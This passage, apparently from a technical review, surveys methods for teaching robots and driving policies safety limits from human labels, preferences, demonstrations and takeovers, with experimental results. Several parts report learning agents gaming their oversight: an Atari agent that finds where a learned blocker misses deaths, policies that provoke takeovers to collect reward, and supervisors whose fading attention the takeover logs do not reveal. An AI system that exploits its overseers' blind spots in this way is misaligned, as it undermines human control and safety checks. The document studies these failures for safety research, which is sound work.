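| Walker2d: walk without exceeding a speed | 1,000 | 4,170 | 2,783 (2,947) | violations in 0.05% of steps (0.16%) |
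| Point Goal: reach targets among obstacles | 1 | 7,892 | 24.7 (26.2) | cost 35.1 (34.2), limit 40 |
| Car Goal: the same with a car-like robot | 1 | 3,867 | 24.3 (27.4) | cost 41.3 (41.7), limit 40 |
| Point Push: push a block among obstacles | 1 | 6,409 | 2.7 (6.0) | cost 30.5 (26.1), limit 35 |

One label per trajectory was enough for position and speed limits. The Goal and Push tasks needed a label for every step, because the robot touches small obstacles only briefly and a label for a long segment doesn't show when contact occurred. The three driving scenarios (a blocked road, a lane change, and overtaking against oncoming traffic) also needed a label for every step. An untrained policy was so unsafe in these scenarios that almost every longer segment would have contained a violation, leaving the classifier with almost no safe examples. With step-by-step labels, the driving policies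 were about as safe as those trained on the true cost.

Labeling every step of the 7,892 trajectories in Point Goal, each 1,000 steps long, takes 7.9 million labels. A person could instead mark where each violation starts and ends, but would still have to watch every recording. The low-effort labels that make the method attractive failed on the tasks that most resemble traffic. Reusing a learned cost on another machine could spread the labeling effort across machines. In the Circle task, a four-legged robot trained on the cost learned from the simple Point robot violated the limit in 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when it trained on the true cost, but its return was also lower (2.00 against 2.69). This works only if the cost network uses no inputs specific to one machine, such as its acceleration.

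### Order without size

Raters can give less detailed answers by watching two trajectories and saying which is safer. The Bradley–Terry model then turns these answers into costs, just as it turns preferences into rewards. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that this tends to underestimate danger. A constraint on average cost depends on the size of the costs, but comparisons mainly establish their order.

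The difference matters because safety costs are often heavy-tailed: most trajectories have low costs and a few have very high ones. Costs accumulate because one failure tends to lead to another. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position a moment later.

Suppose 90 of 100 trajectories have a cost of 10 and the other 10 have a cost of 150. The mean is 24, which exceeds a limit of 20. If the learned cost assigns 40 instead of 150 to the ten bad trajectories, every comparison between trajectories still has the same result, but the mean falls to 13, so a policy that breaks the limit appears to meet it comfortably. Adding safety labels for whole trajectories doesn't reveal the mistake, because 40 and 150 are both above 20 and the labels stay the same.

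Comparisons can carry some information about the size of a difference in cost. According to the Bradley–Terry model, people answer more consistently as the difference grows. But few raters would hesitate between a cost of 10 and a cost of 40, let alone 150. Once all the answers agree, they show only that the difference is large. Li and colleagues found that plain Bradley–Terry training then produces a fairly symmetric distribution of costs, without the long tail.

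### The dead zone

Their method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning, combines comparisons with a safety label for each trajectory. It learns the threshold along with the cost by fixing the learned limit at 0, so that a safe trajectory should have a learned total cost Ĉ of at most 0 and an unsafe one a cost above 0. It treats a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory that lies exactly on the limit. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives

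P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Ĉ)).

For trajectories labelled unsafe, the method replaces Ĉ in this formula with Ĉ − δ, where δ is a positive number. The range between 0 and δ is the dead zone, and the loss for an unsafe trajectory stays substantial until its cost exceeds δ. Without a dead zone, an unsafe trajectory with a learned cost of 1 has a loss of 0.31, and the slope of the loss, which determines how hard training pushes the cost upwards, is 0.27. With δ = 1, the loss is 0.69 and the slope is 0.50, so the push is almost twice as strong. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, the dead zone always gives unsafe trajectories a higher cost and therefore a heavier tail.

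This does not prove that the learned cost has as heavy a tail as the true cost. The extra push depends on the learned cost of a trajectory, so it is the same whether the true cost is 40 or 150. The method therefore also adjusts δ while the policy trains. Raters label a small batch of new trajectories, and the algorithm compares the share they call unsafe with the share whose learned cost is above 0. δ should rise if the learned cost misses violations and fall if it reports too many. But this corrects only for how often violations occur, not how severe they are. In the example above, 10% of trajectories are unsafe whether the bad ones cost 40 or 150, so the adjustment could not distinguish a mean of 13 from a mean of 24. It should help most where policies with frequent violations also have severe ones. It does not make the cost of a rare catastrophe any easier to estimate.

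Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and measured the true cost of the finished policies:

| Training signal for the cost | Goal (limit 20): cost, return | Push (limit 35): cost, return | Button (limit 40): cost, return |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.70, 23.50 | 36.17, 4.77 | 38.25, 8.96 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 26.97, 24.26 | 41.85, 4.09 | 50.78, 9.01 |
| Bradley–Terry with dead zone | 18.50, 23.41 | 34.86, 3.20 | 37.51, 8.73 |
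| Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback | 8.20, 5.78 | 20.05, 1.07 | 4.26, −2.01 |

The plain Bradley–Terry policies exceeded the cost limits by 20 to 35%. Adding the dead zone brought the true cost below the limit on all three tasks, with little loss of return except on Push. An engineer without access to the true cost would not have noticed the difference. On Goal, the learned cost under plain Bradley–Terry settled at 0.12, very close to its limit of 0. On Button, the plain model correctly classified 82% of trajectories as safe or unsafe, compared with 80% for the dead-zone model, even though only the plain model's policy exceeded the limit.

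The experiments gave the method several advantages that a real project would lack. A simulated rater used the true cost to answer 20,000 queries. Of these, 18,000 concerned trajectories from an agent trained with the Lagrangian algorithm that served as the true-cost baseline. The other 2,000 came during policy training, and without them the cost on Goal was 22.70 instead of 18.50. Starting δ at 0.1 gave a cost of 27.46, while starting it at 2 lowered the cost to 16.49 but slightly reduced the return. Li and colleagues chose 1 because it brought the learned costs closest to the distribution of true costs, a comparison that is impossible when the true cost is unknown.

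They also acknowledge that the method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. When they flipped some of the answers, the learned costs on Goal moved steadily away from the true distribution. With 30% of answers flipped, the learned costs were slightly further from it than those from plain Bradley–Terry training. For this test, the researchers reported only the learned costs, not how safe the resulting policies were.

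### Why the segment-label method scores so differently

The result for segment labels in the last row of the table is poor, but Chirra and colleagues had reported a return of 24.65 and a cost of 35.08 for the same method on the Goal task. The results differ partly because Chirra and colleagues allowed a cost of 40, while Li and colleagues allowed 20, and a stricter limit leaves less room to collect reward.

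The limit cannot be the whole explanation, because both papers set it at 35 on Push and the return still fell from 2.68 to 1.07. Even on Goal, the policy used less than half of its allowed cost. The labels are a more likely reason. Chirra and colleagues had labelled these tasks step by step, whereas Li and colleagues appear to have given the method one label per trajectory. The learned cost on Goal then averaged 89.5, while the true cost was 8.2. This is the depot problem on a large scale, with many harmless steps carrying a cost because they often appear in bad trajectories.

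The two papers are therefore compatible. When only whole trajectories are labeled, the dead-zone method uses the labels far better. The segment-label method can perform nearly as well as a known cost on these tasks, but it needs a label for every step. Neither result is based on labels from human raters, so nobody has yet shown which method would do better with labels collected from people in an afternoon.

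### Giving a reason with each preference

Human labels do feature in Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. Their method learns a reward instead of a separate cost, but it asks people to say when safety is the reason for their choice. It has four steps:

1. A network learns a world model, which is a simulator built from recordings of the machine, in this case 600 drives in a car-racing game.
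2. A person drives in this learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately goes off the road some of the time.
3. The person watches pairs of short clips from these drives and says of each clip whether it is safe. If both are, the person also says which is better, or calls them equal.
4. The car plans by trying out many random action sequences in the world model. It carries out the beginning of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, then plans again.

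The answers become target probabilities for the Bradley–Terry formula. If only one clip is safe, the target for that clip is 1. If both are safe, the target for the better one is 0.75. If both are unsafe, the target is 0.5, so the network doesn't learn which one was worse.

These targets determine how far apart training can push the scores of two clips. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by ln 3, about 1.1, which limits how much higher one safe clip can score than another. With a target of 1, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so training can place unsafe clips far below all safe ones. This makes speed less likely to outweigh safety, but it still can, because the planner adds everything into one number and a longer plan can collect many small gains.

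Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that rewards learned in this way prioritise safety. It shows that when the network rates two clips equally, an answer about safety has a stronger effect on its weights than any other answer (0.5 compared with 0.25 under the targets above). This makes safer behaviour more likely but does not limit the number of violations.

In the tests, a person took about 66 minutes to answer 500 questions, an average of 7.9 seconds each, compared with 7.4 seconds for preferences without reasons. The resulting car slowed down before bends. Over ten test drives, it spent significantly fewer steps on the grass or kerb than cars trained on preferences without reasons, whether people could rate clips as equal (p = 0.02) or not (p = 0.004). It also earned a significantly lower return than the car trained with the option to rate clips as equal. The improvement is worth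 an extra half-second per question, though the car was tested only in a video game.

A second person went through the same questions. Among those that both people answered, they disagreed on 2% of the questions that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The car trained on the second person's answers never touched the grass in its tests, but it drove close to the edge a little more often, probably because the second person had accepted borderline cases that the first had called unsafe or skipped. The learned limit thus reflects the standard of the person who answered the questions.

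The method can rank several hazards by giving each its own target. In a version of the game with potholes and other cars, lowering the target for collisions with cars from 1 to 0.98 reduced driving on grass and increased collisions, as expected. The car also hit more potholes, because collisions pushed it into them. When hazards interact, a designer can't set their priorities one at a time.

The car does nothing unsafe outside the world model while it learns, which is the method's main attraction for physical machines. But the recordings used to train the world model must include some failures, or it cannot predict them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging harmless ones, such as a vehicle rolling gently into a foam barrier. Flaws in the world model also make some clips hard to label. In the comparison of the two labellers, both skipped 172 of 600 questions, partly because the clips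 showed impossible events.

### Inferring limits from safe behaviour

Some methods infer the limit from people's behaviour instead of asking for their judgements. Inverse reinforcement learning, the traditional technique for learning from demonstrations, looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that this technique can produce unsafe policies when the demonstrator was obeying a limit.

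The delivery robot's shortcut shows why. Suppose an expert demonstrates the best policy under the two-second limit, taking the shortcut on a random 40% of deliveries. Without a constraint, mixing two routes can be optimal only if both have the same total reward, so inverse reinforcement learning has to assign them equal reward. But then a policy that always takes the shortcut is also optimal, even though it spends five seconds too close to people on every trip.

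Lindner and colleagues avoid the problem by constructing a set of behaviours that are guaranteed to be safe. Their method needs several demonstrations that stay within the same limits, though the demonstrators can have different goals and need not be skilled. It also needs a list of measurable features, and it assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of them. Nobody has to know the weights, the thresholds or each demonstrator's goal.

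Suppose two people steer the delivery robot by remote control. Per delivery, Anna averages two seconds too close to pedestrians and none on the cycle path, while Ben averages no seconds too close and 30 on the cycle path. If both stayed within all the limits, so does a policy that averages one second too close and 15 on the cycle path, because each of its costs lies halfway between Anna's and Ben's. With more demonstrators, every weighted average of their features is safe for the same reason. The method describes this safe region with ordinary cost functions and thresholds, so a standard algorithm can search it for the best policy for a new task.

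Since this argument is about averages, it guarantees only a limit on average cost. It can also be oddly restrictive, because a policy that never came too close and never used the cycle path would fall outside the region until someone demonstrated it. An incomplete feature list is a more serious risk. If the list doesn't include blocking wheelchair ramps, a policy can match Anna and Ben on every listed feature and still block one, which neither of them ever did. The averages are also estimated from a finite number of recordings, so in practice the guarantee holds only with high probability and within a small margin of error. Lindner and colleagues tested the method on grid worlds and in a driving simulation, where the learned limits led to safe driving and carried over to new tasks.

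Recordings of ordinary traffic require even less from people. Rezaee and Yadmellat (2021), in *How To Not Drive*, used vehicle positions that overhead cameras had tracked on US Highway 101. They assumed they knew what each driver was trying to achieve and learned only the constraint. A planner first finds the best trajectory under the current constraint. The algorithm labels a step of this trajectory as forbidden if a separate network rates it as unlike the recorded driving, and labels the human drivers' steps as allowed. A classifier learns a new constraint from these labels, and the planner searches again under it.

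With the finished constraint, the planner's collision and off-road rates were each below 1%. These figures do not predict rates on a real road, because the method assumes that other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the planned car does. This assumption is reasonable when the planned car behaves much as the original driver did, but it is least reliable near a collision, when their drivers would brake or swerve.

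Recorded traffic also doesn't show whether drivers avoid an action because it is dangerous or because they rarely need it. Steering onto the hard shoulder to get around a fallen ladder is rare in any recording, so the classifier may well forbid it. It would also learn to allow tailgating, which is common on busy motorways.

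## How a takeover becomes a training signal

Recorded traffic shows what drivers did but not what they would have refused to do. When a supervisor takes the controls from a policy, the takeover shows both the action the person rejected and the one they chose instead. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez consider a mechanism for human intervention mandatory in every real-world application, but not enough to make a system safe by itself. Researchers have also used these interventions to train the policy, so that people need to intervene less often.

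### What each step reveals

While a supervisor watches, two drivers produce one trajectory. Write a_p for the action that the policy proposes, a_h for the person's action, and let I be 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The machine then carries out

a = (1 − I) · a_p + I · a_h.

The resulting mixture, called the behaviour policy, can be quite safe even when the policy alone would be dangerous.

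Suppose a delivery robot is heading straight for a queue at a bus stop, and a supervisor remotely steers it left. The takeover indicates that this supervisor considered turning left better than going straight, and going straight unacceptable. It doesn't reveal whether the robot would have stopped by itself, because the supervisor intervened first. When the supervisor doesn't take over, they may approve of what the robot is doing or may not be paying attention. Training methods differ mainly in how much of this information they use.

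### Blocking, and a classifier that learns to block

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, used the takeover as a veto. A person watched a learning agent play Atari games, which were slowed down so the person could keep up, and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. The researchers defined what counted as a catastrophe, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. A safe action replaced the blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it acted as a safety filter for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training. Two of the researchers did the blocking.

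In Pong and Space Invaders, the agent caused no catastrophes, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without oversight. In Road Runner, deaths fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points. With an earlier version of the Blocker, the agent learned after 16 million frames to do this in the top right-hand corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, which reduced the death rate by a factor of 20. Training a policy with a learned blocker therefore amounts to searching for the blocker's errors, just as training with a learned reward amounts to searching for the reward's errors.

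The Blocker also had to stay switched on. An agent that was penalised for catastrophes but not blocked never entirely stopped causing them. Even after mastering Pong, the blocked agent attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100 episodes, and it stopped only when the researchers froze its network and removed the randomness from its choices. They attribute the continued attempts to forgetting, in which an agent that no longer experiences catastrophes gradually loses what it learned about them.

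Saunders and colleagues estimated the human time needed as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 involved an attempted catastrophe. Collecting the same 120 examples from that agent would take 110 days. With every method that learns from takeovers, the better the policy already is, the longer someone has to watch for each new correction.

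A later paper, *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019), reports that the classifier that blocks actions was on average 20% more accurate when the agent had a learned model of its environment. With three of four training-set sizes, it caught every bad action in a held-out test set. Even with an accurate classifier, a veto teaches the agent only what to avoid, not what a competent person would do instead. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, describe it as strong negative feedback without any positive feedback.

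### Imitating only the corrections

Imitation learning uses the other half of the information. When a policy is trained to copy recorded driving, small errors take it into states the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger errors. DAgger, an established remedy, lets the partly trained policy influence the driving while a person supplies the correct action at every step. In one version, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the car carries out the person's action or the policy's. But people drive poorly under this arrangement because the car responds to the steering wheel only some of the time, which feels like a lag and leads them to overcorrect.

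*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, lets a person decide when to take over and gives them full control until they hand it back. The method records only these stretches of human control and trains the policy to imitate them. In the researchers' test, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. The policy first learned from 10,000 steps of ordinary human driving, then from five rounds of up to 2,000 corrections each.

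In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. In a brief test with a real car and simulated obstacles, it had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and one road departure, while plain imitation had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues caution that they had too little data from the car to give these differences much statistical weight.

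The method discards the action that prompted the takeover. A policy that was about to brake too late and one that was about to swerve into a parked car are both trained only on what the person did next. The method also discards everything the policy did without being corrected, which is most of the driving in a successful project.

### Charging the policy for takeovers

Keeping the policy's own experience creates a new problem if the policy earns reward while the person is driving. Suppose the delivery robot steers at the first pedestrian it sees, and the supervisor then drives it to the customer's door, where it collects its 10 points for the parcel. Reinforcement learning favours whatever earned those points, so it trains the robot to provoke takeovers.

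Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, prevented this with a method called EGPO, which assigns a cost of 1 to every step under the supervisor's control and sets a threshold for the total per trip. A Lagrange multiplier enforces the threshold, as in ordinary constrained training. The standard rule for updating the multiplier proved highly unstable, so they replaced it with a controller that also responds to how the excess over the threshold is changing. In states where a takeover occurs, EGPO also raises the estimated long-run value of the supervisor's action and lowers that of the actions the policy would have chosen.

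The supervisor was simulated by a trained network that took over whenever it assigned the policy's action too low a probability. Peng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the expected number of failures during training. The bound falls as the supervisor becomes stricter or makes fewer mistakes. They report that, in the MetaDrive driving simulator, both training and the finished policies were safer than with the methods they compared. The bound depends on the supervisor checking every action against a fixed rule, which no human supervisor does.

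*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (2022) used a person as the supervisor. Its method, HACO, again uses constrained optimisation to stop the policy from relying too much on help. Training was safer than with reinforcement learning or imitation learning, but the policies learned to drive slowly and give way too often at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. Takeovers show how a person gets out of trouble, so a policy trained on them gets relatively few examples of that person's normal driving.

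### Scoring both actions

A simpler scheme, which gives a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the action it replaced, fails because reinforcement learning cannot use the −1. It estimates an action's value from the state that follows, and the rejected action was never carried out, so only the +1 remains. When Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) tried this scheme in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, the policy learned to misbehave constantly, since every takeover earned it another point.

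Their solution, Proxy Value Propagation, sets the values directly and does without rewards. Let Q(s, a) be a network's score for action a in state s. Training minimises the average of

[Q(s, a_h) − 1]² + [Q(s, a_p) + 1]²

over the steps with a takeover, plus the average of

[Q(s, a) − γ · max Q(s′, a′)]²

over all steps. Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score.

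The second expression is temporal-difference learning, which moves each action's score towards the discounted best score in the next state. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and, for the robot in front of the queue, turning left scores 1 and going straight scores −1. The action before the takeover led to this state, where the best score is 1, so its score moves towards 0.9, and the score of the action before that moves towards 0.81. A few corrections therefore give scores to a long stretch of driving that nobody labelled.

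With these values, any behavior the supervisor does not interrupt counts as approved. Approaching the queue gets a good score because the supervisor allowed it, and the policy learns to turn where the supervisor turned, even if the supervisor reacted late.

Real people supervised every experiment that used takeovers. Five students took part, all with driving licences and experience of video games. In MetaDrive, with a keyboard as the control device, the results were:

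| Training method | Steps driven by a person | Total steps | Crashes in training | Test trips completed | Crashes per test trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 56 | 4.5% | 1.98 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 130 | 14% | 1.65 |
| Proxy Value Propagation without the second expression | 13,500 | 40,500 | 70 | 22% | 1.28 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | 14,600 | 40,000 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
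| Reinforcement learning on the simulator's reward (TD3) | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |
| Person driving alone | 30,000 | 30,000 | 39 | 97% | 0.39 |

Spreading the values accounts for most of the gain in completed trips. Human supervision also kept crashes during training far below those of unsupervised reinforcement learning, which needed 25 times as many steps. However, the finished policy crashed 0.90 times per trip, more than twice as often as the person and almost twice as often as the TD3 policy. The TD3 policy completed fewer trips, so it may have had less opportunity to crash. A car can hit something and still reach its destination, so the completion rate does not measure safety.

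The method fills half of each training batch with takeovers, so that these rare corrections aren't outnumbered by examples of the policy's own driving. It also removes randomness from the policy's actions, after participants found jittery cars exhausting to supervise. In CARLA, another driving simulator, a version with random actions completed 20% of trips, while the standard method completed 73%.

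### Copying one takeover to the states ahead

A good supervisor takes over before the danger is acute. The corrections then come from fairly safe states, while an unsupervised policy may end up closer to the obstacle, where it has no examples to follow. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, address this by predicting where the rejected action would have led. Their method works as follows:

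1. The policy proposes an action, and a prediction model calculates the path the car would take if it repeated that action for the next ten steps, or one second.
2. The supervisor sees this path as a line of dots on the screen. If it leads to a crash or off the road, they take over.
3. At each step of the takeover, the algorithm records the person's action a_h and the action a_p that the policy would have chosen. It then predicts the states that repeating a_p would have produced.
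4. For the current state and each of the next L predicted states, it stores a preference pair in which a_h is better than a_p.

Suppose the delivery robot is four metres from the queue when the supervisor turns it left. The algorithm also records that at 3.9 metres, 3.8 metres and so on, turning left would have been better than going straight, although the robot never got that close. With L = 4, each step the supervisor drives produces five preference pairs.

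The policy trains on the sum of two losses. One is −log π(a_h | s), averaged over the steps the person drove, where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. This is ordinary imitation. The other is the average over all preference pairs of

−log σ(β · log π(a_h | s) − β · log π(a_p | s)),

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and β is a constant, set to 0.1. This works like direct preference optimisation without the frozen reference copy. It shares that method's weakness that both options can become less likely, which the imitation loss counteracts. In tests with a simulated supervisor, preference training alone completed 4% of trips, imitation alone 42%, and the combination 81%.

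**Choosing how far to copy.** A turn that suits a distance of four metres may be far too gentle at half a metre, where the robot should brake. Copying the takeover further ahead covers more of the dangerous states but makes the labels less accurate. Cai and colleagues express this trade-off in a theorem. Write R_h for the expected total reward of the person's driving and R_p for that of the policy. Then

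R_h − R_p ≤ U / (1 − γ) · ( √( (ε + 4(βM + ln 2) · δ_pref) / (2β) + βM² / 8 ) + 2 · δ_dist ).

δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference pairs differ from those the policy visits on its own. δ_pref measures how much the recorded pairs of actions differ from those the person and the policy would choose in those states. Both run from 0 to 1. A larger L should reduce δ_dist and increase δ_pref. ε is the amount by which the policy's preference loss exceeds the person's, U is the most a single choice of action can change the person's expected future reward, and M limits how far the log-probabilities of two actions can differ.

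The theorem explains why an intermediate L should work best, but it guarantees very little in practice. No policy can fall short of the person by more than U / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the expression in the large brackets is below 1. With β = 0.1, M = 1 and both ε and δ_dist at zero, that expression exceeds 1 once δ_pref is above about 6%. These assumptions are generous, because M = 1 means no action is more than 2.7 times as likely as any other. The bound also covers only lost reward, not the number of safety violations.

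In MetaDrive the best value was L = 4, which extends a correction by 0.4 seconds. Performance declined with longer horizons.

In the test with people, five students supervised the training in MetaDrive. After 10,000 steps, 2,900 of them driven by a person, the policy completed 76% of trips on roads it had not trained on. Proxy Value Propagation completed 46% after the same number of steps, 4,900 of them driven by a person. People driving by themselves completed 95%. A training session took 12 minutes. The comparison shows that the policy learned faster, but not necessarily that its final performance would be better, because Proxy Value Propagation had reached 86% after 40,000 steps in its own paper.

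The supervisor's display might explain some of the difference, but another experiment suggests that the copied preferences also matter. In that experiment, a simulated supervisor applied the same takeover rule to every method. The new method completed 80% of trips after 6,000 steps, close to the supervisor's own 83%, while Proxy Value Propagation reached 56% after 10,000. The new method also did better on two tasks with a simulated robot arm, wiping a table and placing a metal ring over a peg.

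All of this took place in simulators. For most tests, the prediction model was the simulator itself, which a real car would not have. A simple model of the car's motion that treats all other traffic as stationary worked almost as well, with 78% of trips completed compared with 81%. But on a real road, the dots could show a clear path just as another car pulls out. Cai and colleagues also assume that the supervisor always knows the best correction and carries it out accurately. A mistaken takeover would produce several wrong preference pairs instead of one wrong example.

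### When the machine asks for help

The methods from HG-DAgger to Predictive Preference Learning that rely on a person need someone to watch every step in case something goes wrong. Alternatively, the machine can request help. Ensemble-DAgger trains several networks on the same task and estimates the policy's doubt from how much their proposed actions differ. The policy may act only while its doubt is below a threshold, but Ensemble-DAgger gives no way to choose that threshold. Kelly and colleagues proposed learning it from takeovers. They recorded the policy's doubt each time a person stepped in and averaged the last quarter of these values. In simulation, the policy had 12 times fewer collisions per metre when it started from states where its doubt was below the resulting threshold than from states where it was above.

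*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) requests a person's help based on both novelty and risk, within a budget for that help. In 2025 Cai, Peng and Zhou also presented an adaptive intervention mechanism in which the robot decides when to hand over control. They group it with EGPO and Proxy Value Propagation as methods that learn a cost or value to involve humans less often.

The MetaDrive test with real people included two methods of this kind:

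| Method | Who starts a takeover | Steps driven by a person, out of 10,000 | Test trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-DAgger | Policy | 3,800 | 36% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Policy | 3,200 | 45% |
| HACO | Person | 6,300 | 11% |
| Proxy Value Propagation | Person | 4,900 | 46% |
| Predictive Preference Learning | Person | 2,900 | 76% |

The number of steps driven doesn't measure the work of watching. With Predictive Preference Learning, the person drives 2,900 steps but also has to monitor the other 7,100. With ThriftyDAgger, the person could in principle do something else until the robot requests help, which would let one person look after several robots. But they have to understand an unfamiliar situation as soon as the request arrives. Frequent requests also bring back the problem HG-DAgger was designed to solve, because control passes back and forth at moments the person did not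 choose.

The more serious safety objection is that a policy can be confidently wrong, in which case it does not ask for help. Peng and colleagues warn that passengers in a self-driving car trained this way would face significant risks because they would not fully control it. Saunders and colleagues had already set a strict requirement for any algorithm that decides when a person should watch. For every new kind of catastrophe, it must either block the action itself or make sure someone is looking. Measuring disagreement among networks does not meet this requirement, because networks trained on the same examples can share the same mistake. A machine that asks for help and also lets the person take over at any time would be safer, but the person would still have to keep watching.

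### Fewer takeovers, or less attention?

Takeovers become rarer during training when the policy improves, but also when the supervisor gets tired, comes to trust the machine or looks away. Kelly and colleagues needed fewer corrections in their last round and attribute this to the policy having learned to stay out of danger. Peng and colleagues treat the absence of a takeover as a sign that the policy's behaviour matches what the person wants.

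A bound in the appendix to Proxy Value Propagation separates the two explanations. Let m be the share of steps in which the policy does something the person would reject but the person does not step in. Let h be the probability that the person's own action is bad, and ψ the share of steps under the person's control. The share of steps with an unwanted action is then at most

m + h · ψ.

Suppose takeovers fall from 30% to 10% of steps, while h stays at 1%. If the supervisor is as alert as before and m stays at 0.1%, the limit falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. If the supervisor has become careless and m has risen to 0.4%, the limit rises to 0.5%. The takeover log is the same in both cases because it records ψ but not m.

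Both MetaDrive studies tested the policy without a supervisor, which shows whether the policy has improved but not how well the supervisor protected the machine during training. Measuring that protection requires counting all the unwanted actions the policy attempted, including those a person stopped. Saunders and colleagues counted both attempted and completed catastrophes. The policy is improving if attempts become rarer and none succeed, but if takeovers become rarer and attempts do not, the supervisor is missing more attempts.

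A simulator can count attempts automatically from the true cost. On a real machine, a rater could review a random sample of the stretches without a takeover. One could also show the supervisor recordings of dangerous situations from time to time and measure how many the supervisor catches.

Takeover rates are also hard to compare across studies because participants receive different instructions. Participants in the Proxy Value Propagation study were encouraged to take over whenever they would have driven differently, while those in the Predictive Preference Learning study were told to take over only if the predicted path looked unsafe, illegal or contrary to what they wanted. A more tolerant instruction lowers the takeover rate even if the policy stays the same. The Proxy Value Propagation participants also worked for no more than an hour at a time and then rested for at least three hours,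 so they were fresher than a safety driver at the end of a shift.

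## Takeover-based training on real vehicles and robot arms

Since 2024, researchers have used human takeovers to train policies for a campus vehicle, a car learning to park, and robot arms that assemble shelves and make espresso. A simulator can reset a crashed car and count the crash automatically, but on a physical machine someone has to repair the damage, and near misses go uncounted unless someone records them.

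### A vehicle that learned on campus roads

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, applied Proxy Value Propagation outside the simulator. Their method, H-DSAC (Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic), keeps the targets of 1 for the person's action and −1 for the rejected one, and still needs no task reward. But for each action, the network now predicts a bell curve of possible values, with a mean Q and a standard deviation σ, instead of a single score.

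The reason is that ordinary value networks tend to overestimate. The policy favours the action with the highest score, so it often picks actions whose scores are too high by chance, and temporal-difference learning then copies the error to earlier steps. A learned spread dampens this. Apart from a constant that sets how fast the spread adapts, the loss for a target y is

(y − Q)² / (2σ²) + ln σ,

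so training pushes the mean towards the target with a force of (y − Q) / σ². Suppose the target is 1 and the mean is 0.2. The push is 3.2 if σ is 0.5, but only 0.2 if σ is 2. Targets therefore move the mean strongly where outcomes have been consistent and weakly where they have been erratic.

Takeovers give the most definite targets because they put all the probability on exactly 1 or −1. For other steps, the target is a random draw from the curve predicted for the next state, which keeps more of the spread. Training pulls σ towards the size of the remaining error, so the predicted curve narrows for actions that people have judged repeatedly.

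The policy chooses actions by their mean value, plus a small bonus for variety, so the spread does not make the vehicle cautious. Suppose waiting behind a cyclist always scores 0.5, while squeezing past scores 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise. Both have a mean of 0.5, so the policy has no reason to prefer waiting. To avoid the gamble, it would need another rule that penalises a large σ.

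In the MetaDrive simulator, H-DSAC completed 83% of test trips and Proxy Value Propagation 80%, each after 50,000 steps, of which a person drove about 15,000. H-DSAC crashed 0.31 times per test trip and Proxy Value Propagation 0.65 times, but their crash counts during training were similar (32 and 34). The 80% completion rate is close to the 86% in the original Proxy Value Propagation study, which makes this a partial replication by a second research group. HG-DAgger's results were less consistent, with 30% of trips completed here and 4.5% in the earlier study. Small differences between the two papers mean little because different people drove with different controls.

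In the real-world test, an unmanned ground vehicle drove on the roads of Tianjin University among pedestrians, bicycles and cars. Its policy received the vehicle's speed and position in the lane, 240 obstacle distances derived from a laser scanner, and the next 30 checkpoints of the route. A driver could take over with a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps per second, or about 2.8 hours, although the paper reports roughly two.

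For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle behaved almost randomly and the driver took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. Takeovers rose again at around 50,000 steps, when the vehicle met more complex traffic, and by 80,000 it completed the route without help. In tests it also drove a second route it had not trained on, passing a stationary vehicle and crossing a busy junction.

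This is good evidence that a policy can learn to drive a short route in an afternoon, but it provides little evidence about safety. Li, Wang and colleagues do not report the vehicle's speed, the number or experience of the supervisors, the number of test drives, or whether the vehicle hit or nearly hit anything. They also tested no other method on the vehicle for comparison. They claim "low safety costs" for the real-world results, but their only collision figures come from the MetaDrive simulator. While the policy was still acting at random, the safety of everyone nearby depended on how quickly the driver reacted.

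### Robot arms that combine demonstrations, corrections and practice

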